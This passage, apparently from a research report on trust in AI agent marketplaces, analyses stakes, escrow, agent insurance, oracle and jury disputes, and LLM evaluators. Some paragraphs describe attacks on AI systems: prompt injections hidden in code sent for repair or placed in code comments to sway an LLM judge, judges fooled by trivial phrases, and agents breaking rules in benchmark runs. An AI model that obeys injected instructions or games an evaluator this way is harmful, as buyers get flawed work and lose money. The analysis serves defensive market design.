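An honest repairer can pay a smaller fee and work up from small jobs, or pay $200 (its profit from four repairs) at once. AgentValve's limit assumes every root is honest, and someone has to choose the roots and decide how much trust they may give. EigenTrust depends on its seeds in the same way. Anduin does not need seeds, but it cannot help a buyer with no history.

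### Testing the limit

AgentValve's developers tested whether fake accounts could raise the limit, using a network built from Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents. They marked five groups as hostile and attached up to 10,000 fake accounts to each. Under two simpler policies, which let a buyer pay more as a provider's positive feedback or sales volume grew, the amount at risk rose in proportion to the number of fake accounts, but under AgentValve it did not change. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

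Trust is scarce in the same network, which has 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. Only 1.8% of possible buyer-provider pairs have any route between them. Most links hold far less trust than a $200 repair would need. The median is about $12, even though the developers optimistically counted every past payment as a satisfied purchase. They tried payments of up to about $12 between pairs with a route, and 44% failed because the links were too small. Limits on the length and number of routes blocked others, and even under the loosest limits only half of the payments went through. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment went through.

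Approving a payment over a single direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, depending on the network's fees. That is at most about 0.1% of the price of the repair but 4 to 21 times the price of the lookup. A route of eight links costs roughly $0.11 to $0.56.

Attackers can also pose as buyers, send payments through honest agents, and post negative feedback to destroy the trust between those agents. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of routes. If a route may have at most *H* links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between them. With an eight-link limit on the Ethereum network, attackers destroyed an average of $3.60 of trust per dollar paid.

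An attacker can block trust without destroying it by repeatedly reserving a route and staying silent until the deadline. AgentValve has no complete remedy. Blocking a few busy links could do a lot of harm, since removing the most important link in the Ethereum network disconnected about 12% of the pairs that had a route.

The limit caps how much buyers have at risk at any one moment, but their losses can still add up over time. If a repair contains a hidden flaw that the company does not notice before the deadline, the contract releases the trust and the provider can use it again. If the company also posts positive feedback, the provider gains another $200 of trust. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to find flaws but ties up trust that honest providers need.

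AgentValve also counts only the price of the job. The company could lose another $2,000 through the coding agent's access to its servers, and the contract holds no money in reserve to cover that loss. Even when the company discovers the damage in time and posts negative feedback, the coding agent keeps the $200 and pays no compensation.

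## Setting a deposit that makes cheating unprofitable

Under AgentValve, a provider that cheats can lose trust but no money. A stake puts the provider's own money at risk, which gives it a reason not to cheat, and the stake can also be used to compensate the buyer.

### How large the deposit has to be

Let *G* be what a provider gains by cheating, *S* its stake, *R* the future income it would lose with its reputation, and *p* the probability that someone detects and proves the cheating. Cheating does not pay if

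*p*(*S* + *R*) ≥ *G*, which means *S* ≥ *G*/*p* − *R*.

The probability of being caught applies to reputation as well as to the stake because an agent that cheats undetected loses neither. *AME* (2026), a proposal for paying contributors to generative AI, makes the same assumption and finds that even a small stake makes cheating unprofitable if the reputation loss is large enough.

Suppose the coding agent's reputation is worth $60, slightly less than it would earn over four repairs from the $16 premium estimated earlier from eBay. The agent could save $110 by spending $40 on the repair instead of $150. If the buyer has a 50% chance of proving that it did so, the stake must be at least 110/0.5 − 60 = $160. To deter a theft that earns the agent $2,000, the stake must be at least 2,000/0.5 − 60 = $3,940, almost 20 times the fee.

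| Chance of proving the cheating | Stake that deters $110 of skimping | Stake that deters a $2,000 theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | $1,940 |
| 50% | $160 | $3,940 |
| 20% | $490 | $9,940 |
| 10% | $1,040 | $19,940 |

Better detection can therefore make the required stake much smaller. A check that raised the chance of proving theft from 20% to 50% would cut the stake needed to deter it by $6,000. The table also assumes that a proven cheat loses everything it deposited. If the contract takes only half, the stake has to double.

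A human employer may threaten a penalty and then decide it is not worth imposing. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) points out that a smart contract avoids this problem by slashing a provider's stake automatically when a check fails. In that paper's design, a slashed provider cannot work again until it tops up its stake. A failed check can also reduce the provider's future income by moving it to a probation tier, because later rewards depend on tier.

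### What it costs to lock up the money

An honest provider gets its stake back but cannot use the money in the meantime. If capital costs 10% a year, locking up $3,940 for 30 days costs about $32, and the careful repairer's profit on the job is only $50. A lock of about 46 days uses up the whole profit. A higher price could pay for a longer lock, but good work is worth $300 to the buyer and costs $150 to do, so no price that both sides would accept can cover more than about 139 days. A flaw that exposes card numbers could easily stay hidden for longer than that.

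Stakes for riskier work can be far larger. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing economies of AI agents, calculates a stake of $376,259 for a single high-risk task under its moderate settings. At 10% a year, locking that up for a month would cost about $3,100. The paper concludes that only providers with cheap capital, such as institutions, staking pools and operators with idle money, could sensibly take such work. Like an entry fee, a large stake excludes poor providers even if they are honest.

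### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

A provider with a good reputation gets more work and so has more to steal, but the deterrence condition treats the gain from cheating as fixed. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a provider's reputation has a level (how well buyers rate the provider) and a maturity (how much recent evidence supports the rating). Together they determine *v*, the value of the business that buyers entrust to the provider in each period. A provider with a perfect score but no history gets no business, and neither does one with a long history of terrible scores.

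In each period the provider either works honestly or betrays its customers. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business, less the cost of doing good work and of locking up a stake. If the provider betrays its customers, it immediately takes a share θ of that business, then forfeits its stake, pays a fixed cost to restart, and returns with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The provider values a dollar earned next period at β dollars today.

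The paper's numerical examples use a fee of 6 cents and a theft of 70 cents per dollar of business. The calculation here also assumes that β = 0.9, reputation changes very slowly, restarting costs $500, and a new identity earns almost nothing, and it ignores the cost of good work. An honest provider with $1,000 of business per period earns $60 each period, which is worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = $600 over its whole future. Cheating would bring in $700 − $500 = $200, so the provider stays honest. With $10,000 of business per period, honesty is worth $6,000 and cheating $6,500. The provider switches to cheating once its reputation brings in more than $5,000 of business per period.

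Without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting in this simplified case whenever θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β), meaning that a provider can steal more from each dollar of business than it would ever earn in fees on it. If β were 0.95, the same fees would be worth $12,000 to the larger provider, and a better reputation would make it more honest. The danger is therefore greatest with providers that care little about future income, perhaps because their operators expect to leave the market soon.

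A stake that grows with the provider's business can make honesty more profitable than betrayal. Suppose the provider must deposit 20% of the value entrusted to it, and locking up each dollar costs 3 cents per period. With $10,000 of business, betrayal now brings in $5,000 − $500 = $4,500, while honesty is worth $5,400. These figures hold only if every cheat forfeits its stake. If only half did, betrayal would bring in at least $5,500 on average, more than honesty.

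Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. Larger stakes generally narrowed the range of reputations at which betrayal was profitable. That range was generally wider when a cheating agent could keep part of its old record than when it had to start afresh. A permanent identity therefore does little good if the market rates agents by an average that one proven theft barely lowers after 1,000 good jobs. No one has yet tested the model against data from agent markets.

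### When a stake is too large

Raising the stake also makes honest work less profitable. In a version of the model where every provider stays honest, a higher stake never increases effort and can reduce it. Providers invest in quality to win future business, and that business is worth less when it requires locking up more capital. A higher stake could therefore prevent theft but slightly lower the quality of repairs.

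If capital is expensive, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for a provider with a lot of business. In the simplified model, this never turns an honest provider into a cheat, but the model applies only when the fee exceeds the cost of locking up the stake. When the fee is lower than that cost, honest work loses money. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a larger stake could then lead more providers to cheat, though they leave the proof for later work. Honest work on the coding job would lose money if the market held its $3,940 stake for a year, which would cost $394 against a fee of $200.

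They advise setting the smallest deposit that still prevents betrayal and, where possible, paying interest on it. If the deposit earned 8%, locking it for 30 days would cost the coding agent about $6 instead of $32.

### Other ways to cover the loss

Escrow makes the fee work like a stake. If the buyer can prove skimping before the contract releases the $200, the provider has that $200 plus its $60 reputation at risk. Half of $260 is $130, which is more than the $110 it would save by skimping, so it needs no further deposit. Deterring the $2,000 theft would still require a stake of $3,740, and escrow doesn't protect against a flaw that appears after release. The contract must also act on the evaluator's decision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, notes that some designs could record the decision without making the payment depend on it.

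A provider can also back a single claim with money. This is called a warrant, and researchers have tested it with AI traders. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for agents that carry out tasks. The provider writes a promise that a program can check, such as never sending data to anyone outside an approved list, and deposits a reserve to back it. While the agent works, software logs its actions and sends the buyer a signed hash of the log, so the provider cannot change the log later without being detected. A buyer who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, and loses the dispute if the log is missing or altered. If the verifier confirms the breach, the contract pays the buyer a fixed sum.

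Logging costs less than a cent per session. Hua and colleagues tested the checks on 709 benchmark runs in which an agent had broken a rule. The checks caught 63.6% of them using the existing logs and 79.8% after the researchers added missing details, such as explicit records of what the user had approved. In simulated customer service, the checks caught only 16% to 19% of violations using the existing logs. At a 16.3% detection rate, deterring the $2,000 theft would require a stake of about $12,200.

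These rates describe agents that misbehaved while their logging software worked properly. The system does not cover an operator that tampers with the logging, or an agent that delegates work to another agent that has no logging. It is more useful to a buyer who worries that an honest provider's agent is unreliable than to one who suspects the operator.

Under a platform guarantee, the marketplace refunds the buyer. In *Reputation and Regulations*, Xiang Hui and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when eBay added buyer protection. Sellers improved, low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, and total welfare rose by an estimated 2.9%. Buyers also paid a smaller premium to sellers with a reputation badge. This reduces *R* in the deterrence condition, so a guarantee has to come with some other penalty for cheating.

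A buyer guarantee had bad results on Eachnet, an early Chinese site modelled on eBay. In October 2001 the site began refunding cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of sales in full. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) used these changes to estimate the effect of protection. Going from no cover to full cover reduced the chance that a sale earned positive feedback by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 54%. The drop was larger for expensive goods. Prices rose, fewer listings ended in a sale, and markets with more cover had fewer listings and sellers. About three-quarters of the fall in positive feedback remained when the researchers compared each seller only with itself, so the arrival of worse sellers explains only part of it.

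Eachnet and eBay probably differed in who ultimately paid for refunds. Eachnet paid them itself, while a cheating seller risked only bad feedback, a warning and, after three warnings, a ban. Traders exchanged money offline, so Eachnet had no payment to withhold. eBay's current rules provide for sellers to reimburse the site or the buyer. Weak identity checks do not explain the failure, since Eachnet checked every trader's government ID. A marketplace that refunded x402 payments without holding a stake or an escrowed fee would be in much the same position as Eachnet.

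Insurance moves the loss to an insurer, which charges for taking on the risk. Without it, a customer may recover very little. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under a similar cap, a company that had paid a provider $200 could recover at most $200 of its $2,000 loss.

Insurance for AI agents already exists. Fortune (2025) reported the July launch of AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance with audits and certification. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs (2026) announced what it called the first policy for AI voice agents based on AIUC's standard. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and the results persuaded insurers to cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.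 An anonymous coding agent would have trouble getting this kind of insurance, which was written for a known company with a product to test.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Who is kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's stake | The provider up to its stake, then the buyer | Honest providers without spare capital |
| Escrow | The provider up to its fee, then the buyer | Providers that cannot fund the work before payment |
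| Warrant | The provider up to a fixed payout, then the buyer | Providers whose work no simple rule can check |
| Platform guarantee | The platform, unless it can recover the money from the seller | Sellers the platform cannot identify or charge |
| Insurance | The insurer up to the policy's limit, funded by premiums | Operators that are anonymous or fail the insurer's tests |

### One stake behind many jobs

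A stake that deters theft on one job may be too small when an agent works on several jobs at once. Suppose the coding agent has a single $3,940 stake and repairs payment pages for two companies at the same time. Stealing from both earns it $4,000. If each company independently has a 50% chance of proving the theft, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. The agent's expected loss is 0.75 × $4,000 = $3,000, so stealing is profitable. With three companies, stealing is profitable even if all three are certain to prove the theft, because the agent gains $6,000 and can lose at most $4,000. The three companies would have to share the $3,940 stake.

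Hua and colleagues' system has this weakness because one reserve backs the promises to all customers. The contract pays claims in the order it receives them, and later claimants must wait until more money arrives. A buyer can check the reserve before hiring the agent, but other claims may empty it before the buyer files one. The provider can also empty it by posing as a customer, making its own agent break the promise, and collecting the payout. The researchers note that this would work only once because the provider would lose its reputation, which is worth $60 in the coding agent's case.

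Locking a separate stake for each job, as *AgentCity* does, solves the problem. Ten simultaneous repairs would then tie up $39,400. Hua and colleagues suggest that restaking, which pledges one deposit to several services, could use capital more efficiently. But sharing a deposit brings back the original danger unless something limits the total that a provider could steal.

One stake can reasonably cover many exchange-rate lookups. A seller that serves 1,000 false rates at a cent each takes in $10, so a $20 stake is enough for all of them if there is a 50% chance of proving the cheating. It would not be enough if the seller could profit from a large transfer that relied on one of those rates.

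### When an honest provider loses its stake

Suppose that a fraction *e* of honest jobs also ends in slashing. Honesty then avoids only part of the expected loss, and the deterrence condition becomes

(*p* − *e*)(*S* + *R*) ≥ *G*.

No deposit is large enough to deter cheating if honest providers are as likely to lose their stakes as dishonest ones. Honest providers will leave well before wrongful slashing becomes that common. With $3,940 staked and $60 of reputation at risk, the repairer's $50 profit disappears if more than 1.25% of its honest jobs end in slashing.

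In Hua and colleagues' tests, the checks wrongly flagged 6.7% of honest runs as violations with the existing logs and 7.4% with the fuller ones. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife, and the check flagged the email because her address was in his request but not on the approved list. If every buyer filed a claim and the verifier was wrong 7.4% of the time, an honest coding agent would lose $296 per job on average.

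The claimant's bond is meant to discourage false claims, since the provider keeps it if the claim fails. A buyer with a 7.4% chance of wrongly winning $2,000 would gain $148 on average without a bond, so a bond of about $160 makes a random false claim unprofitable. But the same log and rule always produce the same verdict, so the bond does not stop a buyer who can predict when the check will go wrong.

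A buyer can also cause a real violation by hiding malicious instructions in the code it sends for repair. Hua and colleagues would pay this claim, reasoning that agents should resist such attacks. In an open market, paying such claims makes every stake a reward for a successful prompt injection. The reward is smaller if buyers receive only their proven losses and the rest of the stake goes elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a forfeited bond could go to an insurance pool instead of the harmed party. Sending the bond to a pool would also stop a provider from recovering its own stake through an accomplice who poses as a victim.

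False claims are a familiar problem on human marketplaces. Under its *Seller protections*, eBay offers Top Rated Sellers in Canada up to $8 for return postage when a buyer falsely reports that an item was not as described, and removes the resulting bad feedback. These benefits go to established sellers, though a newcomer with little capital may be least able to absorb the loss from a false claim.

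### When nobody can prove what happened

If the chance of proving a theft falls to 1%, deterring it takes a stake of $199,940, and if proof is impossible, no stake will deter it. Many of the promises a buyer cares about most are hard to check. A program can check whether an agent sent money to a forbidden account, but not whether it wrote secure code. When an agent runs a command on a server, the log can show that the buyer approved the command without showing what the command did.

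Suppose card numbers leak from the repaired page six months later. The coding agent may have planted the flaw or made an honest mistake, or the company may have introduced the flaw in one of its two updates since the repair. The market could slash the provider's deposit after any leak, whatever the cause. This would avoid arguments about fault, but honest providers would be insuring the company against its own mistakes and would have to charge for it.

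Limiting the provider's access also reduces the stake it must post. If it can steal only the $200 fee, a $340 stake is enough when the chance of proving that it cheated is 50%. But the provider could still exploit a hidden flaw after the market has returned the stake.

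## Deciding who was right when a job is disputed

A stake or an escrow payment protects the buyer only if somebody rules that the provider broke its terms. If the coding agent's operator can bribe or impersonate that judge, the operator keeps its $3,940 stake however badly the agent behaves. A buyer who can do the same could take an honest provider's stake. Requiring a deposit therefore shifts the trust problem from the provider to the judge.

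Agent markets are too new to have much of a record of disputed jobs. Oracles, which are systems that report outside facts to programs that cannot observe them, have a much longer record. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, use oracles to decide which bets win. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that Polymarket, a large prediction market, had sent 182,671 questions to an oracle called UMA by the end of November 2025.

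An oracle can be wrong by mistake or because somebody profits from the error. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can buy bets on the losing side once an outcome is clear, when they cost almost nothing, and then push the oracle into declaring them winners. In an agent market, the equivalent is to deliver a worthless repair and get it approved.

### One named evaluator

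*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for escrowed jobs, leaves the decision to a single address, called the evaluator. The buyer creates a job with a description, an expiry time and an evaluator. The two sides agree on a price, say $200 for a repair, and the buyer locks that amount in the contract. The provider submits a hash of the finished repair. The evaluator then approves it, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund.

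The buyer cannot withdraw the money once the contract holds it, which protects a provider that has started work. But the buyer names the evaluator and may name itself. A dishonest buyer could reject a good repair and keep both the code and the $200, so a careful provider should check the evaluator before accepting a job. The standard's sample code creates the opposite bias, because it pays the evaluator a percentage of the price for approving the work and nothing for rejecting it.

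Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can rule arbitrarily, and the standard offers no appeal. An evaluator that earns $1 from a $200 job might well take a $20 bribe unless it has a stake or a reputation to lose. Because the evaluator can be a smart contract, a market could put a panel or an appeal process behind the single address.

In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, an operator who had run a similar system since December 2025 reported that the evaluator was the complex part, especially for subjective work. Another developer objected that a rejection ends the job even when a minor revision would fix the work.

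### Running the work again

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, several parties can run it and compare results. Suppose each of three parties is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Using three parties instead of one requires two extra runs.

Truebit, a design from 2017, reruns only the step in dispute. When a challenger disagrees with a party's published result, the two compare their versions of the program's state at the halfway point. This shows which half contains the disagreement, and they repeat the process on that half. After 30 rounds, they have narrowed a dispute over a billion steps to a single step, which the blockchain runs to decide who was right.

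Neither method suits the coding job. Producing three careful repairs would cost $450, more than the $300 that a good one is worth, and three sound repairs would not be identical. The parties can rerun an agreed set of tests on one repair, which settles whether the page loads but not whether the repair has a hidden flaw.

### Accepting a claim unless someone objects

UMA saves effort by examining only claims somebody challenges. A proposer posts an answer with a bond, which cryptonewz (2025) put at $750 for Polymarket. The answer stands if nobody objects during the challenge period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days.

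A challenge can lead to a vote among people who have staked UMA's token. They submit hidden votes and reveal them later, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their stake. In Polymarket's newer contracts, the first challenge normally cancels the proposal and prompts a new one, and only a challenge to the replacement goes to a vote. Nechepurenko found that the median time from that later challenge to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the contract version.

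This design relies on someone checking the claims. Suppose an outsider can inspect a repair for $50 and receives the provider's entire $750 bond for exposing a false claim. Inspecting is profitable only if more than 50/750 of the claims, about 6.7%, are false. But the market for repairs would already have collapsed once about 6.5% were false, so the bond alone would attract inspectors too late. The buyer has a better reason to check, since it could lose $2,000.

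### Juries and rival versions

Kleros, an arbitration service on Ethereum, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees and take money from those in the minority. The losing side can appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one. If each juror costs $20, a hearing before three jurors costs $60 and an appeal to seven jurors costs $140, so one appeal would bring the total to $200, the full price of the repair.

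Augur, another prediction market, lets token holders dispute an outcome by staking tokens on a different one, and the required stake grows with each round. If a dispute grows large enough, Augur splits into rival versions, one for each outcome, and holders must choose where to move their tokens. Those who choose the false version should end up with tokens that nobody wants. A split can take about two months, so it makes sense only as a deterrent that protects the whole system.

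### The median of many reports

Chainlink supplies prices to smart contracts by collecting reports from a group of operators and taking the median. If seven operators report an exchange rate and three of them lie, the median still falls within the range of the four honest reports. Four liars could set the median to any value, so somebody must choose operators who are really separate parties.

The method is fast and needs no vote, but Liu and colleagues note that such feeds cannot answer questions that require interpretation. Such a feed would work for the one-cent exchange rate but not for judging a repair.

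| Design | Cost | Delay | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named evaluator (ERC-8183) | Evaluator's fee | Up to the job's expiry | None after a ruling |
| Repeated execution | Each extra run | About as long as the job | Rerunning the disputed step, in Truebit |
| Challengeable claim (UMA) | A bond, lost if the claim fails | Hours to two days, plus about three days for a vote | Token holders' vote |
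| Jury (Kleros) | Juror fees, which more than double on appeal | Days to weeks | Largest appeal panel |
| Staked dispute (Augur) | Stakes that grow each round | Weeks, or about two months for a split | A split into rival versions |
| Median (Chainlink) | Operators' fees, shared among users | Seconds to minutes | Whoever chooses the operators |

### A bribe that costs nothing

Kleros and UMA reward voters for agreeing with one another because the contract has no other way to determine the truth. A voter who expects the others to vote honestly therefore earns more by voting honestly too. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an attack on this scheme, called "P + epsilon".

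Suppose 11 jurors must decide whether a repair was good, and it was in fact bad. Each juror who votes with the majority earns $10 (P), and the others earn nothing. The provider's operator sets up a smart contract that will pay $11 (P plus an epsilon of $1) to every juror who votes "good", but only if "bad" wins.

| One juror's vote | Payoff if "bad" wins | Payoff if "good" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | $10 | $0 |
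| "Good", without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| "Good", with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, each juror earns more by voting "good" whatever the others do. If they all do so, "good" wins 11 to 0 and the operator owes nothing. It needs funds only to make the promise believable. The most it could have to pay is 5 × $11 = $55, if "bad" won 6–5.

Juror deposits raise the bribe an operator must promise. If jurors in the minority also lose $50, the bribe has to exceed $60. At $61 each, the operator still pays nothing if the bribe succeeds and at most $305 if it fails, far less than the $3,940 stake that a false verdict would save.

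Jurors could resist the bribe by arranging for six of them to vote "bad" while five collect it, but they would have to trust one another. Another defence is a ballot that prevents voters from proving how they voted, so the briber doesn't know whom to pay. UMA's hidden votes don't prevent this, because voters reveal them before a briber would have to pay.

Appeals force the briber to promise more because each one goes to a larger panel. A panel of 11 is followed by one of 23 and then one of 47. At $61 a vote, the most the briber could owe on the panel of 47 is $1,403. However, the briber still pays nothing at any stage where the bribe works, and someone has to pay for the appeal.

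Liu and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, in which anyone who believes a vote was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can take stake from jurors who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the victims. Jurors then risk a loss even when they are in the majority, so a bribe must cover that loss too. The remedy relies on the reviewer's honesty, but routine disputes would never reach the reviewer.

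Voters also need to be paid for their effort. In a simulation with Polymarket and UMA data, Liu and colleagues found that rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets their system accepted, under baseline assumptions about the cost of checking. A $120 reward would be 60% of the price of a $200 repair. Under the low-cost assumptions, the figure was $20, which is more realistic for a job this size.

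### What it costs to control a vote

A large token holder can decide a vote without bribing anyone. For a vote to be secure, Liu and colleagues require the stake needed to control it to be worth at least as much as an attacker would gain from a false ruling. This requirement deters an attack only if the attacker would lose that stake. Suppose controlling the vote takes $65 million in tokens. If nobody can slash the winning side's tokens and the scandal cuts their price by 20%, the attacker loses only $13 million.

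That loss is also the same whether the attacker corrupts one ruling or several at once. It would never be worth taking for one $200 repair, but if the same voters ruled on 10,000 repairs with $3,940 staked on each, they would control $39.4 million.

A few wallets hold most of UMA's votes. Another survey titled *SoK*, a 2025 paper on prediction markets, reported that the top five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. It recommends secret ballots and larger, freshly drawn panels on appeal.

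### Two disputed rulings

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading volume. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed "yes" as the outcome although no qualifying agreement existed. Another user challenged the proposal, but the final ruling was still "yes". The implied probability of a deal rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, according to cryptonewz.

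Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the ruling to a large UMA holder who cast many "yes" votes. Polymarket conceded that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users". A large holder can also influence small holders. *SoK* points out that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer, because the losing side forfeits money.

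*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the other ruling, in a market with over $200 million in trading volume on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. Users proposed and disputed both answers before the vote ended in "no". Traders accused UMA of centralised control, and its co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

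Spreading the votes among more people might have prevented the Ukraine ruling, because anyone could see that no deal existed. It would not have clarified what counts as a suit, which Polymarket needed to define before anyone placed a bet. "Repair the payment page" is just as vague if the job description doesn't list the browsers and payment methods that must work.

Clarifications can help, but they give power to whoever writes them. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications on Polymarket. Most came after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer.

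Both problems appeared together in June 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. The following month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation.

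### How often people dispute and overturn claims

Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1%. Only 253 of those disputes concerned a replacement proposal, the stage at which the newer contracts can send a question to a vote. The famous rulings are therefore exceptions, but some involve a lot of money. Wen and colleagues put the total trading volume of disputed markets at $972 million.

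Disputes often arise only because someone made a proposal too early. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they observed were to proposals made before the specified time.

Nechepurenko's figures imply that roughly three in five challenges changed the answer on the newest contracts in the data between August and November 2025. The settled answer differed from the first proposal in about 86 of 54,856 cases. All 86 must have been among the 144 that drew a challenge, because an unchallenged proposal settles as proposed. The other proposals were not necessarily right, since a false claim that nobody notices also settles as proposed.

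These newest contracts use a managed version of UMA's oracle, which can restrict proposals to an approved list of addresses. People disputed 0.26% of proposals on this version, compared with 2.6% on an older one. The approved list may have lowered the rate, but the two versions handled different questions at different times, and Nechepurenko could not establish when the restriction was in force. One address made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November.

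An audit by OpenZeppelin describes further administrative controls, including a way to pause a question before anyone proposes an answer. To reduce errors, Polymarket and UMA have made the system less open. Restricting who can propose answers doesn't change who votes, so the Ukraine problem remains.

### Language models as evaluators

A language model can read a job description, the delivered code and both sides' arguments in seconds. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA on 89.6% of questions, and the worst on 71.4%.

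The results measure agreement with the published rulings rather than accuracy, so a model that rejected the Ukraine ruling would have lost a point for being right. The results could also overstate the models' performance, since a model that ignored the instruction might have found the published ruling. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

The study also had four models predict from a market's rules whether anyone would later dispute it. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent market probably cannot rely on a model of that generation to spot every job description that will lead to a dispute.

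ThoughtProof, a developer of AI evaluators, reported results from its own test in the ERC-8183 discussion. Three models all agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones. Two of the three were almost equally strict, so a panel of three offers less variety than it appears to, and models can make the same errors.

These tests leave out a danger in disputed jobs, where the provider writes much of what the evaluator reads and can use it to influence the verdict. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues showed that some language-model judges would mark an answer correct even if it contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A provider could also get a bad fix approved by putting a prompt injection in a code comment.

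Consistency can make such attacks easier. In Wen and colleagues' test, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of questions. A provider that knows which model will judge its work can privately try different versions until one passes. The evaluator should therefore run its own tests and treat code comments as untrusted, and the market should not announce in advance which model will judge.

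### A ruling worth paying for

Suppose a language model evaluates every repair and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. With escrow alone, a careful provider earns an average of 0.9 × $200 − $150 = $30 per job instead of $50, so it can stay in business. If each wrong verdict also took its $3,940 stake and $60 worth of reputation, it would lose another $400 per job on average. An evaluator with this error rate might be reliable enough to decide whether to release a fee, but not whether to slash a deposit.

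The risk is much smaller if only challenged jobs go to the model. If buyers challenge 1% of honest repairs and the model gets 10% of those wrong, a provider loses its stake on one honest job in 1,000, at an average cost of $4. Buyers should have to post a bond to challenge a job, as they do for warrant claims, to keep challenges that rare.

For the $200 repair, the two sides could agree on tests before the buyer funds the job, let a program run them, and send contested results to a human reviewer. If the reviewer charges $100 per review and reviews 1% of jobs, this adds an average of $1 per job. ERC-8183 has no built-in appeal, so the market would have to add this process to the evaluator's contract. The process could still miss hidden flaws.

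Ramji and colleagues cite a $1 minimum for an evaluator, which is affordable here but not for a lookup. A wrong exchange rate costs the company two cents to fix, so checking each one for $1 would waste money even if every rate were wrong. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, developers of a test version described charging the smaller of a fixed fee and the job's whole budget. With a $1 fee, the contract would take the lookup's entire one-cent budget, give 0.8 cents to the evaluator and 0.2 cents to the project's treasury, and leave nothing for the seller.

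Buyers could instead share a $1 check on one lookup in every 1,000, which would add 10% to the price.

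## Proving which software did the work

An evaluator can inspect a finished repair without learning which software produced it. A coding agent could advertise a leading model but use a cheaper one, and its work could pass the agreed tests despite a flaw that the better model might have avoided. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model, another company's model, or a quantized copy of the advertised one, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. A provider can also substitute on only some requests, which is harder to notice.

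The coding agent's operator may itself be a victim. If it buys access to its model through a gateway, a service that resells models from several companies, the gateway can make the same swap.

### Swaps in the market

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways. The researchers first put 55 questions to 24 models through their makers' own services and trained a classifier to recognise each model by features such as the accuracy, length and structure of its answers. They then asked the gateways the same questions. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from OpenAI's own service. Among the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and was below 50% at three of them. One gateway also charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

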